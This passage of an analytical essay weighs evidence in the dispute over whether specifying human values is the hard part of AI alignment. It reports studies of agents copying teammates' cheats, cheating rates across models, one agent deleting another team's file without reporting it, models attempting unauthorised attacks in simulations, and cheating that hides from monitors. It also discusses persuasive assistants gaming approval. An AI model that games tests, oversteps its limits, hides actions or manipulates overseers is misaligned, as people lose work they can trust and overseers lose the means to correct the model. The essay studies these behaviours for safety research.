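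The misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, so raising the model's honesty above its original level removed somewhat under half of its other bad behaviour. Bensinger's remark that half a goal doesn't attract the other half seems partly wrong for language models, in which good traits tend to occur together, as do bad ones. One explanation, included in a review of earlier work in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), is that a broadly bad character is easier for training to find than a narrowly bad habit. If so, a broadly good character might also be easier to find than a list of separate good habits, as Pope would hope. But the traits are only loosely connected, and the same connection lets a small amount of bad data do widespread damage.

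The review also describes models that misbehave only when certain words or contexts appear. Mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, made these models look normal on general tests, but they still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the bad training. A model can behave this way without being an actress with secret plans. Still, a model that answers ordinary questions well may misbehave on prompts nobody has tried yet, so Simplicia's conversation with GPT-4 was weak evidence for the reason Doomimir gave.

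### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run many AI agents together, and each agent's behavior then depends partly on what the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and Vaid varied its contents.

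| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, and a statement that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An empty record on a new problem, after an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
| An empty record on a new problem, after an empty record on an earlier one | 32% |
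| A cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
| No cheating neighbour, in the same networks | 2% |

The 94% comes from agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone. One entry in a shared record can't have changed their knowledge of right and wrong much, so the experiment is mainly about what governs their actions. An innocent explanation is that an agent infers from an accepted cheat what the people in charge allow. A new employee who sees a manager approve padded expenses might likewise conclude that padding is company policy.

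That explanation doesn't cover everything Vaid found. In experiments that changed only the label, most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, even though the label meant that nobody would allow it. Some of them may have picked up an idea that hadn't occurred to them. If so, part of their earlier good behaviour came from not having thought of cheating, and shouldn't be credited to their values.

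In Kovarik's version of the dispute, this is a failure of robustness under very mild pressure, since nobody threatened the agents, tricked them or trained them further. It is also very different from the danger that worries MIRI, because an agent with a firm hidden goal of its own wouldn't be so easily influenced by the agents around it. These agents behaved more as if they had weak habits than as if they were playing a part, like Doomimir's actress.

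### Why the differences between models help both sides

Gray Swan's tracker also compares how often different models cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

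Among the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Gray Swan recorded cheating in 18.6% of runs for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon.

Optimists can point to the 0.8% figure. All of these systems are language models trained in broadly similar ways, and some developers have almost eliminated a behaviour that METR found persistent in 2025. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. These results match what 1a3orn would predict, which is that conduct improves if developers decide what to punish and do it well, and that greater intelligence doesn't undo the improvement.

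The MIRI authors can cite the same range of cheating rates in support of their view. Gray Swan's rates don't measure how well models can say whether an agent should delete another team's file, but Gemini 3.8 Flash is unlikely to be nearly 80 times worse at this than GPT-6.2 Astra. If the models are about equally good at answering such questions, knowing the right answer doesn't explain why some cheat so much more than others, and their answers are almost useless for predicting what they will do. AISI's finding also fits this view, because more capable models would cheat less if competence alone produced good conduct.

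The range of scores is good evidence that knowing human values is separate from caring about them, as the MIRI researchers said. It is also good evidence that ordinary training can greatly improve conduct, which they had doubted. A low score is ambiguous, though, because a model that has stopped cheating and one that has become better at hiding it would both score close to zero. METR warned that developers who punish every cheat a monitor catches may end up with a model that cheats in ways the monitor misses.

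Good conduct in one setting also doesn't guarantee good conduct in another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers an earlier model from the family that later came top of Gray Swan's ranking. AISI told the model only to complete a cybersecurity test, simulated everything it did, and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI may have corrected this by the time it released GPT-6.2, and repeating AISI's simulations on that model would show whether it had. Such tests cannot yet cover the case that Bensinger and 1a3orn were arguing about, in which an AI's plans are too complicated for anyone to evaluate.

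## How to tell whether a claim about the hard part was defended, revised or reinterpreted

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 bear on how hard it is to make an AI care about human values, but they can't show whether anyone changed their mind about it. In an endnote to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett wrote that MIRI's arguments from ten years ago matter far less than its current ones. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people whose past arguments keep failing in the same direction deserve less attention now. The commenter added that they could earn it back by explaining what they got wrong and what they learned.

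The commenter's point matters most to newcomers, who can't yet judge the technical arguments and have to rely partly on track records. A track record is of little use if people can change what their old claims meant.

### Three responses and a test for each

Suppose an engineer writes in spring that the foundations are the hard part of building a bridge, and her crew finishes them in a month. She could defend her claim by producing a memo from that spring showing that she meant the foundations on the far bank, which nobody has dug yet. She could revise it by admitting that she expected clay and the crew found rock. Or she could reinterpret it by saying that "foundations" meant whatever keeps a bridge standing, in which case nobody can say they were easy until the bridge has stood for a century.

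| Response | What the person does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Keeps the claim and denies that the new evidence bears on it | Does a text from before the evidence already contain the distinction? |
| Revision | Gives up part of the claim | Does the person name something they now believe less? |
| Reinterpretation | Keeps the words but changes what they mean | Does the new reading forbid any observation? |

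A person can defend one part of a claim while revising another and reinterpreting a third. Reinterpreting isn't always dishonest, since the new reading may be what the author meant all along.

Barnett once met the test for a defence himself. The household robot example comes from a LessWrong thread, *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*. In it, a researcher who had argued at length that training an AI with rewards need not make it want rewards complained of hearing that everyone had long understood this. Barnett replied with his own post from December 2019 about a small network that learns to walk to the nearest key. He wrote there that the network was hardly optimising for anything and was just following a rule of thumb. The post's date shows, without relying on his memory, that at least one person had made a similar point by then.

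Barnett also asked whether other people who had never thought it would be hard to build a well-behaved household robot had said so when others were publishing papers on the problem. One commenter remembered a talk arguing that a popular method for learning people's preferences wouldn't make an AI accept correction. Barnett didn't think this amounted to predicting that it would be easy to make a roughly human-level AI behave. He recalled many people warning that such methods would fail for a superintelligence, but far fewer making that prediction.

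Old texts are easy to quote selectively, so it helps to write down what you expect them to contain before reading them. *Predicting The Past* (2026) recommends that historians make their interpretations testable by describing in detail what missing evidence would show if it ever became public. Yudkowsky has said he wishes he had an archive of his old conversations, and both sides could say now what they would expect to find in it. The MIRI authors should expect to find people consistently distinguishing what an AI predicts from what it wants, even when discussing how an AI could learn values. Barnett should expect to find people describing a reliable judge of outcomes as something important that they lacked, though the archive might contain both kinds of evidence.

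A revision should be specific enough for others to check. In the same thread, the researcher who had written about alignment since 2014 said they had been wrong to expect long-horizon reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of long tasks, to take up most of the computing power used in training. They had worried that this would make alignment harder. Because the researcher described the old forecast instead of only saying "I've updated", someone could later ask whether the new reasoning models made it look better than the researcher had thought.

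A reply on MIRI's behalf also listed a specific early MIRI prediction as falsified. MIRI had predicted that advanced AI was unlikely to come mainly from adding computing power without deep new insights into intelligence.

### The order of events

The clearest revision in the dispute between Barnett and the MIRI authors concerns when AI would learn to use language. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become as fluent as GPT-4 before it could match people in science generally, and called this "an update to some of our models of AI". He identified a belief that had turned out to be wrong, although he didn't say which models had changed or by how much.

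Barnett's evidence for the old expectation includes a 2010 exchange on LessWrong. Someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and added that he would have to try to remember the line.

The remark means something different in context. Its writer compared the gap between the two abilities to the gap in intelligence between Einstein and George W. Bush. The writer then imagined someone 60 years earlier who accepted that a computer might one day play a legal game of chess but could not believe that one could beat several grandmasters at once. Computers had made that progress in a few decades, and the writer doubted that getting from English to controlling the Earth would take as long.

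The remark is mainly about how long the interval between the two abilities would be. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the paper on learned optimisation, argued that events haven't refuted it, because a superintelligence that arrived by 2050 would still fit if we count from GPT-3 in 2020. But if the two abilities are nearly equally difficult, there should be little time when AI can talk fluently but is still too weak to be dangerous, and Barnett's hopes depend on that period.

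Barnett and Bensinger still disagreed about whether the failed forecast about language was evidence about alignment. A commenter called Gallabytes said Yudkowsky had very clearly seen it as a major part of the problem that AI would understand human concepts only late. Bensinger replied that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would master language years before superintelligence, he was fairly sure Yudkowsky wouldn't have answered that this solved a major part of alignment. Barnett claimed only that the 2010 exchange gave "some support" to Gallabytes's view, and that expecting language so late might explain why Yudkowsky wrote about genies that misread wishes. Bensinger answered that a remark can be consistent with a claim without supporting it.

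Bensinger is right that a forecast about timing isn't a claim about the hard part. Such a forecast can still affect how hard specification looks, because people can use an AI's understanding of them only if the AI gains it while it is still weak enough to correct.

A 2008 essay by Yudkowsky on what he called magical categories suggests that he did once connect specifying human values with the hard part of alignment. He wrote that novices think the problem is to coerce an AI into doing what people want, but that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good". Zack Davis, who wrote the dialogue between Simplicia and Doomimir, quoted this in another LessWrong thread to someone who insisted that the problem had always been getting the AI to care.

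Davis's opponent replied that these quotations were better than earlier ones, and thought Yudkowsky's view might have changed between 2008 and about 2013, by which time people often repeated that an AI would understand but not care. The opponent also thought that Yudkowsky, like most people, was surprised in 2022 that AI systems grasped fuzzy human concepts so well while still being bad at many other tasks.

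But the opponent kept a narrower version of the old claim. Even very intelligent people don't fully understand what they mean by "goodness", because their values would change if they thought about them for longer. An AI would therefore fully understand goodness only after people had lost the power to shape its goals. This version would be false if an AI fully understood goodness while it was still weak enough to correct, but such an AI would be hard to recognise because nobody understands goodness well enough to check its answers.

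Bensinger also asked for concrete ways that AI's early language ability would help people handle a superintelligence. Someone suggested making AI systems reason in written English, which people could read. MIRI had already started something similar, the Visible Thoughts Project. Bensinger accepted that language models open up some new research directions with a reasonable chance of being slightly useful, but not that they solve a major part of the problem. By this stage both sides considered early language ability good news but disagreed about how much it helped.

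The date of a revision also matters. Martin Randall noted in the discussion that GPT-3 came out in 2020, so someone could have finished updating by 2021 or 2022 and truthfully report that GPT-4 hadn't surprised them. Asking only what changed after GPT-4 would miss that earlier revision, and expecting the same person to update again in 2023 would count the evidence twice.

### What reviewers made of the dispute a year later

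Randall later reviewed Barnett's post and argued that the whole community had changed its mind. Randall said that in 2007, people thought it would be impossible to safely extract even approximate human values and put them in a convenient form. They thought hand-written values were too simple and a superintelligence that could extract human values would kill everyone, so they looked for alternatives such as corrigibility. Randall argued that by 2023 they had learned that a properly trained language model can extract these values without killing anyone, at least so far. Randall wrote "we" partly because the change was general and partly to make readers less defensive.

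Randall thought many of them had forgotten changing their minds, and considered noticing such changes an underrated skill. Randall, now middle-aged, easily remembered major changes of belief from adolescence but found it much harder to think of any from later decades, even though the world had changed a great deal. Someone who has forgotten an old belief will sincerely deny having held it, so a sincere denial doesn't show whether they are defending their original claim or have revised it and forgotten.

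A second comment, which Randall labelled as mostly feelings, was about authors who reinterpret their own essays. Randall thought that someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 knows their contents better than someone who read them in 2008 and is relying on memory, and that this applies to Yudkowsky too. Randall also disliked the denials' implication that the young Yudkowsky wrote badly and attracted bad readers.

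Seth Herd thought the post was important but badly executed, partly because of its tone. Herd was torn about nominating it because Barnett had been rather confrontational, and thought Davis's dialogues had done much better at refining the main questions. Tone also affects how people respond to evidence. Someone accused of rewriting history has a strong reason to defend everything they wrote, and is less likely to volunteer that a belief has changed.

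The MIRI authors have a good defence of their account of what they meant. Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky and Soares for ten years, vouched for it. He was baffled that anyone could think they had held a different view all that time without ever stating it. Authors also know which steps they left out. A parable about a burning building can't cover everything that might go wrong with an AI, and a writer naturally chooses the failure that readers will grasp most easily.

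Researchers also leave things out of public writing for other reasons. One who joined the field in late 2017 warned against reading too much into conference papers, because peer reviewers object to some motives for doing the work. The researcher had heard of one reviewer who found a paper technically solid but wanted it rejected because it was motivated by the safety of artificial general intelligence, which the reviewer didn't believe in. The same researcher had begun by thinking of alignment as the search for a utility function that an AI could safely optimise, and readily admitted that "in hindsight this was clearly wrong."

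An author's testimony is good evidence of what the author believed but much weaker evidence of what readers could have learned from the text. Randall's argument is about the text and Bensinger's is about what his colleagues believed, so both could be right.

### Readings that forbid nothing

Barnett said Yudkowsky had expected people to need a solution to the shutdown problem by the time an AI was aware of its own situation. Language models in 2023 seemed to be approaching that point, and they weren't resisting shutdown. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's article on the subject was still basically correct because it was about consequentialist agents, which choose actions for their long-term results, and language models were barely consequentialist. But the commenter conceded having assumed, like Yudkowsky, that intelligence and agency were closely linked, and that AI would start reasoning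 about consequences before it understood its own situation.

Barnett objected that if a consequentialist agent resists correction more or less by definition, then the article is right only in a trivial sense, and people can build helpful assistants that aren't consequentialist. His objection would succeed if the commenter called a system consequentialist only after it had resisted shutdown. But the commenter made an empirical claim, expecting that developers will build agents with long-term goals and that those agents will find ways around the rules they were trained to follow.

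The commenter's example is an assistant that must ask permission before doing anything unusual. It always asks, but it is very persuasive and can choose the wording most likely to get approval. The commenter admitted that this would be hard to spot early on, because users who approve more of the assistant's plans may simply be getting better plans. To test this, researchers could have someone else reword the requests neutrally and see whether people still approve them as often. This interpretation of the claim rules something out only if the person who holds it agrees beforehand that the result of such a test would count as evidence.

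People in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days* argued about the same difficulty more generally. One commenter expected AI to look great until it "explodes", and compared predicting its failures to predicting the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A critic replied that a theory is weaker if it is compatible with anything that happens before the explosion. The critic's own theory made many detailed predictions about current AI, so their estimate of alignment's difficulty changed from week to week.

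Suppose the critic's theory gave a 90% chance that current models would behave well in some test, and a vaguer theory gave 50%. Good behaviour would then favour the critic's theory by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1, and five such independent results would favour it by about 19 to 1. But the commenter who expected an explosion denied being in this position, because they thought both theories predicted much the same in the short term. If both gave 90%, good behaviour would favour neither. The commenter accepted that still being alive in 20 or 30 years would count against the pessimistic theory.

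This position is coherent, and some dangers do give no warning. But someone who holds that good behaviour from today's models is no evidence against the theory can't treat bad behaviour from the same models as evidence for it. If the cheating that METR found supports the MIRI view, then a model that stops cheating must count against that view at least a little.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in a draft reply to Barnett, though he thought Barnett had misunderstood the situation. He argued that people would have treated it as bad news if GPT-4 had lacked common sense about morality, so the fact that it has common sense must be at least slightly good news.

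The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed a way to judge such cases in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He distinguished a programme's hard core, which its supporters won't give up, from a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Adjusting them is normal. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away what has already happened. Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, since it may recover, but he expected them to be honest about its record.

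In these terms, the claim that it is hard to make an AI care belongs to MIRI's hard core, and the forecast about language belongs to the protective belt. MIRI can reasonably give up the forecast, but the adjusted view should then predict something new. Bensinger argued in 2023 that training for competence improves an AI's knowledge but not its motives, which suggests that models could know what users want and act otherwise, as o3 did in 2025. O3's behaviour counts in the programme's favour, although Pope's rule about rewarding bad actions predicts much the same.

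### How large the update should be

Suppose a good outcome needs both an adequate specification of human values and a way to aim an AI at it. Before GPT-4, someone puts the chance of having the specification in time at 50% and the chance of being able to aim an AI at it at 5%, and treats the two as independent. The chance of getting both is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. Because of GPT-4, they raise the first figure to 90%, and the chance of getting both rises to 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%.

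The chance of success has nearly doubled, from 2.5% to 4.5%, but the chance of failure is still 95.5%. Barnett could fairly call this a significant update and Yudkowsky could fairly say that it hardly changes the outlook.

The same method can turn statements about shares of the problem into probabilities. Difficulty can be measured by how many times you must halve 100% to reach the chance of success. A 50% chance takes one halving, and a 5% chance takes about 4.3. In the example, specification accounts for 1 of the 5.3 halvings, or about 19% of the difficulty, which happens to be close to the 20% limit Soares put on choosing the goal. The table holds the chance of success at aiming fixed at 5% and varies specification's share of the difficulty.

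| Specification's share of the difficulty | Implied chance of solving it | Chance of getting both | Gain if specification is completely solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 4.9% | 3% better |
| 20% | 47% | 2.4% | About twice as good |
| 50% | 5% | 0.25% | 20 times as good |

The final chance is 5% in every row. Someone who had always given specification 1% of the difficulty should barely update. Someone who gave it half should become 20 times as hopeful, but only because they started at 0.25%. Soares's limit allows an update of up to about a factor of two. If he did give specification close to 20%, he can't dismiss complete success on it as negligible, but he can still say that GPT-4 hasn't achieved it.

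The two chances may not be independent. If an easily built judge of outcomes also helps developers train an AI's goals, the chance of aiming the AI successfully might rise from 5% to 10%, and the total chance of success would rise from 4.5% to 9%. Langosco's question about how the function would help therefore matters for the larger part of the problem as well as the smaller one.

A person may also discover a requirement they had overlooked. *JDP Reviews IABIED*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people could build the equivalent of human judgement into a machine, use it to constrain a superintelligent planner, and still not have solved alignment. The judge also has to be competent in every field it evaluates. A judge with excellent values but no knowledge of biology couldn't tell whether a plan for a new vaccine was safe.

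If someone had never considered that competence before and now gives it a 50% chance, their total becomes 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0225, slightly below the original 0.025, even though they fully accept Barnett's good news. To others, they would seem to be refusing to update. They can show that they did update by reporting both changes and explaining why the new requirement belongs in the calculation.

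### Predictions that could divide the two sides

When Barnett asked for something that models would still fail at by 2028, Soares didn't answer at first because he suspected the request rested on a misunderstanding. He didn't dispute that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at identifying what is worth optimising for, since he thought ordinary people couldn't do this directly either. The two men could therefore expect the same result from any test of ordinary judgement and still disagree about what it meant.

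Soares eventually offered a test that uses a model trained only on text up to 1990. A variant uses a modern collection of text with everything written by the alignment community removed. In both versions, an examiner would look for an indirect answer such as CEV.

Soares considered the test only tangential because such proposals contain very little about what is good. People make them after realising how hard it is to describe the good directly. Passing the test would be some evidence that a model can think deeply and originally about the subject.

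Researchers have trained models only on old text, such as Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models whose training text stops at various dates from 1913 to 1946. A model that small might fail because it reasons badly, so its failure would be weak evidence about larger models. Removing the alignment community's writing from a modern collection would leave enough text to train a large model, but traces of that writing would survive in novels, news reports and other people's summaries. The examiner would need to search for those traces before trusting a pass.

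Marking the answers would also be difficult. Long before 1990, philosophers had defined the good as what a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. A model could apply that idea to machines and produce something close to CEV without much originality. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how close to CEV an answer must be, and use markers who don't know which model wrote it.

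Attempts at betting haven't gone much better. The researcher who complained in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days* had tried and failed to agree on a bet with Soares. Another researcher and Yudkowsky agreed only on a bet about when AI would meet a challenge based on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seemed to the first researcher to have little to do with the danger. Someone who shared the pessimists' view felt that demands for immediate bets were unfair, because if warning signs come late, a pessimist will lose any bet about the near future but look evasive for refusing one.

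A commenter under Barnett's post made a more useful prediction. The commenter was willing to bet that as tasks became less like a model's training, almost any measure of overall ability would get worse faster than measures of alignment. If so, a model in a very strange situation would become useless before it became dangerous.

The MIRI authors have reason to expect the opposite in some cases. The maze network that learned to seek red things, for example, kept its skill in the new maze but went to the wrong place. Researchers could give models increasingly unfamiliar tasks, score their competence and conduct separately, and see which declines first. A result for today's models wouldn't settle what happens with a superintelligence, but the two sides would at least have made different predictions.

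### A procedure for two people who disagree

A supervisor and a junior theorist can use these tests before the evidence is in, when neither has a past claim to protect. For example, the supervisor might say that the hard part is making an AI care about human values.

1. They write the claim down in the supervisor's words, with the date, and agree on an example of what it doesn't cover.
2. They split success into parts that can fail separately, and define each one clearly enough for a third person to tell them apart.
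3. Each privately gives every part a chance of success, assuming that the earlier parts have succeeded. The junior theorist shows the numbers first, so that the supervisor's don't influence them.
4. For each part, they write down one result that would raise the number and one that would lower it, and by roughly how much.
5. Before consulting an old text, they write down what they expect it to contain.
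6. When a result comes in, each changes the number before explaining the change. They keep the old sheet and give any new requirement its own line.

The junior theorist's sheet might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Part | Chance | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can describe the goal well enough | 0.9 | A model judge stays accurate when a system searches ten times harder for high scores | Rewording a case changes the judge's verdict more often than it changes people's |
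| Training makes the AI pursue that goal | 0.2 | On unfamiliar tasks, models lose competence before they start to behave badly | Models that have stopped cheating under observation still cheat when they believe nobody is watching |
| The AI keeps the goal as it becomes more capable | 0.25 | Three successive models trained in the same way cheat no more as their abilities grow | Cheating rises with ability although the training hasn't changed |

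The junior theorist's three chances multiply to 0.045. Suppose the supervisor's are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.08, which multiply to about 0.043. If the two compared only their totals, they would think they agreed. But the junior theorist thinks training is slightly more likely to fail at giving an AI the right goal than at making the goal last, while the supervisor thinks the goal is far more likely to be lost later. They should therefore run different experiments next. If a model trained to behave well starts cheating as it becomes more capable, they can check their sheets to see which of them expected it.
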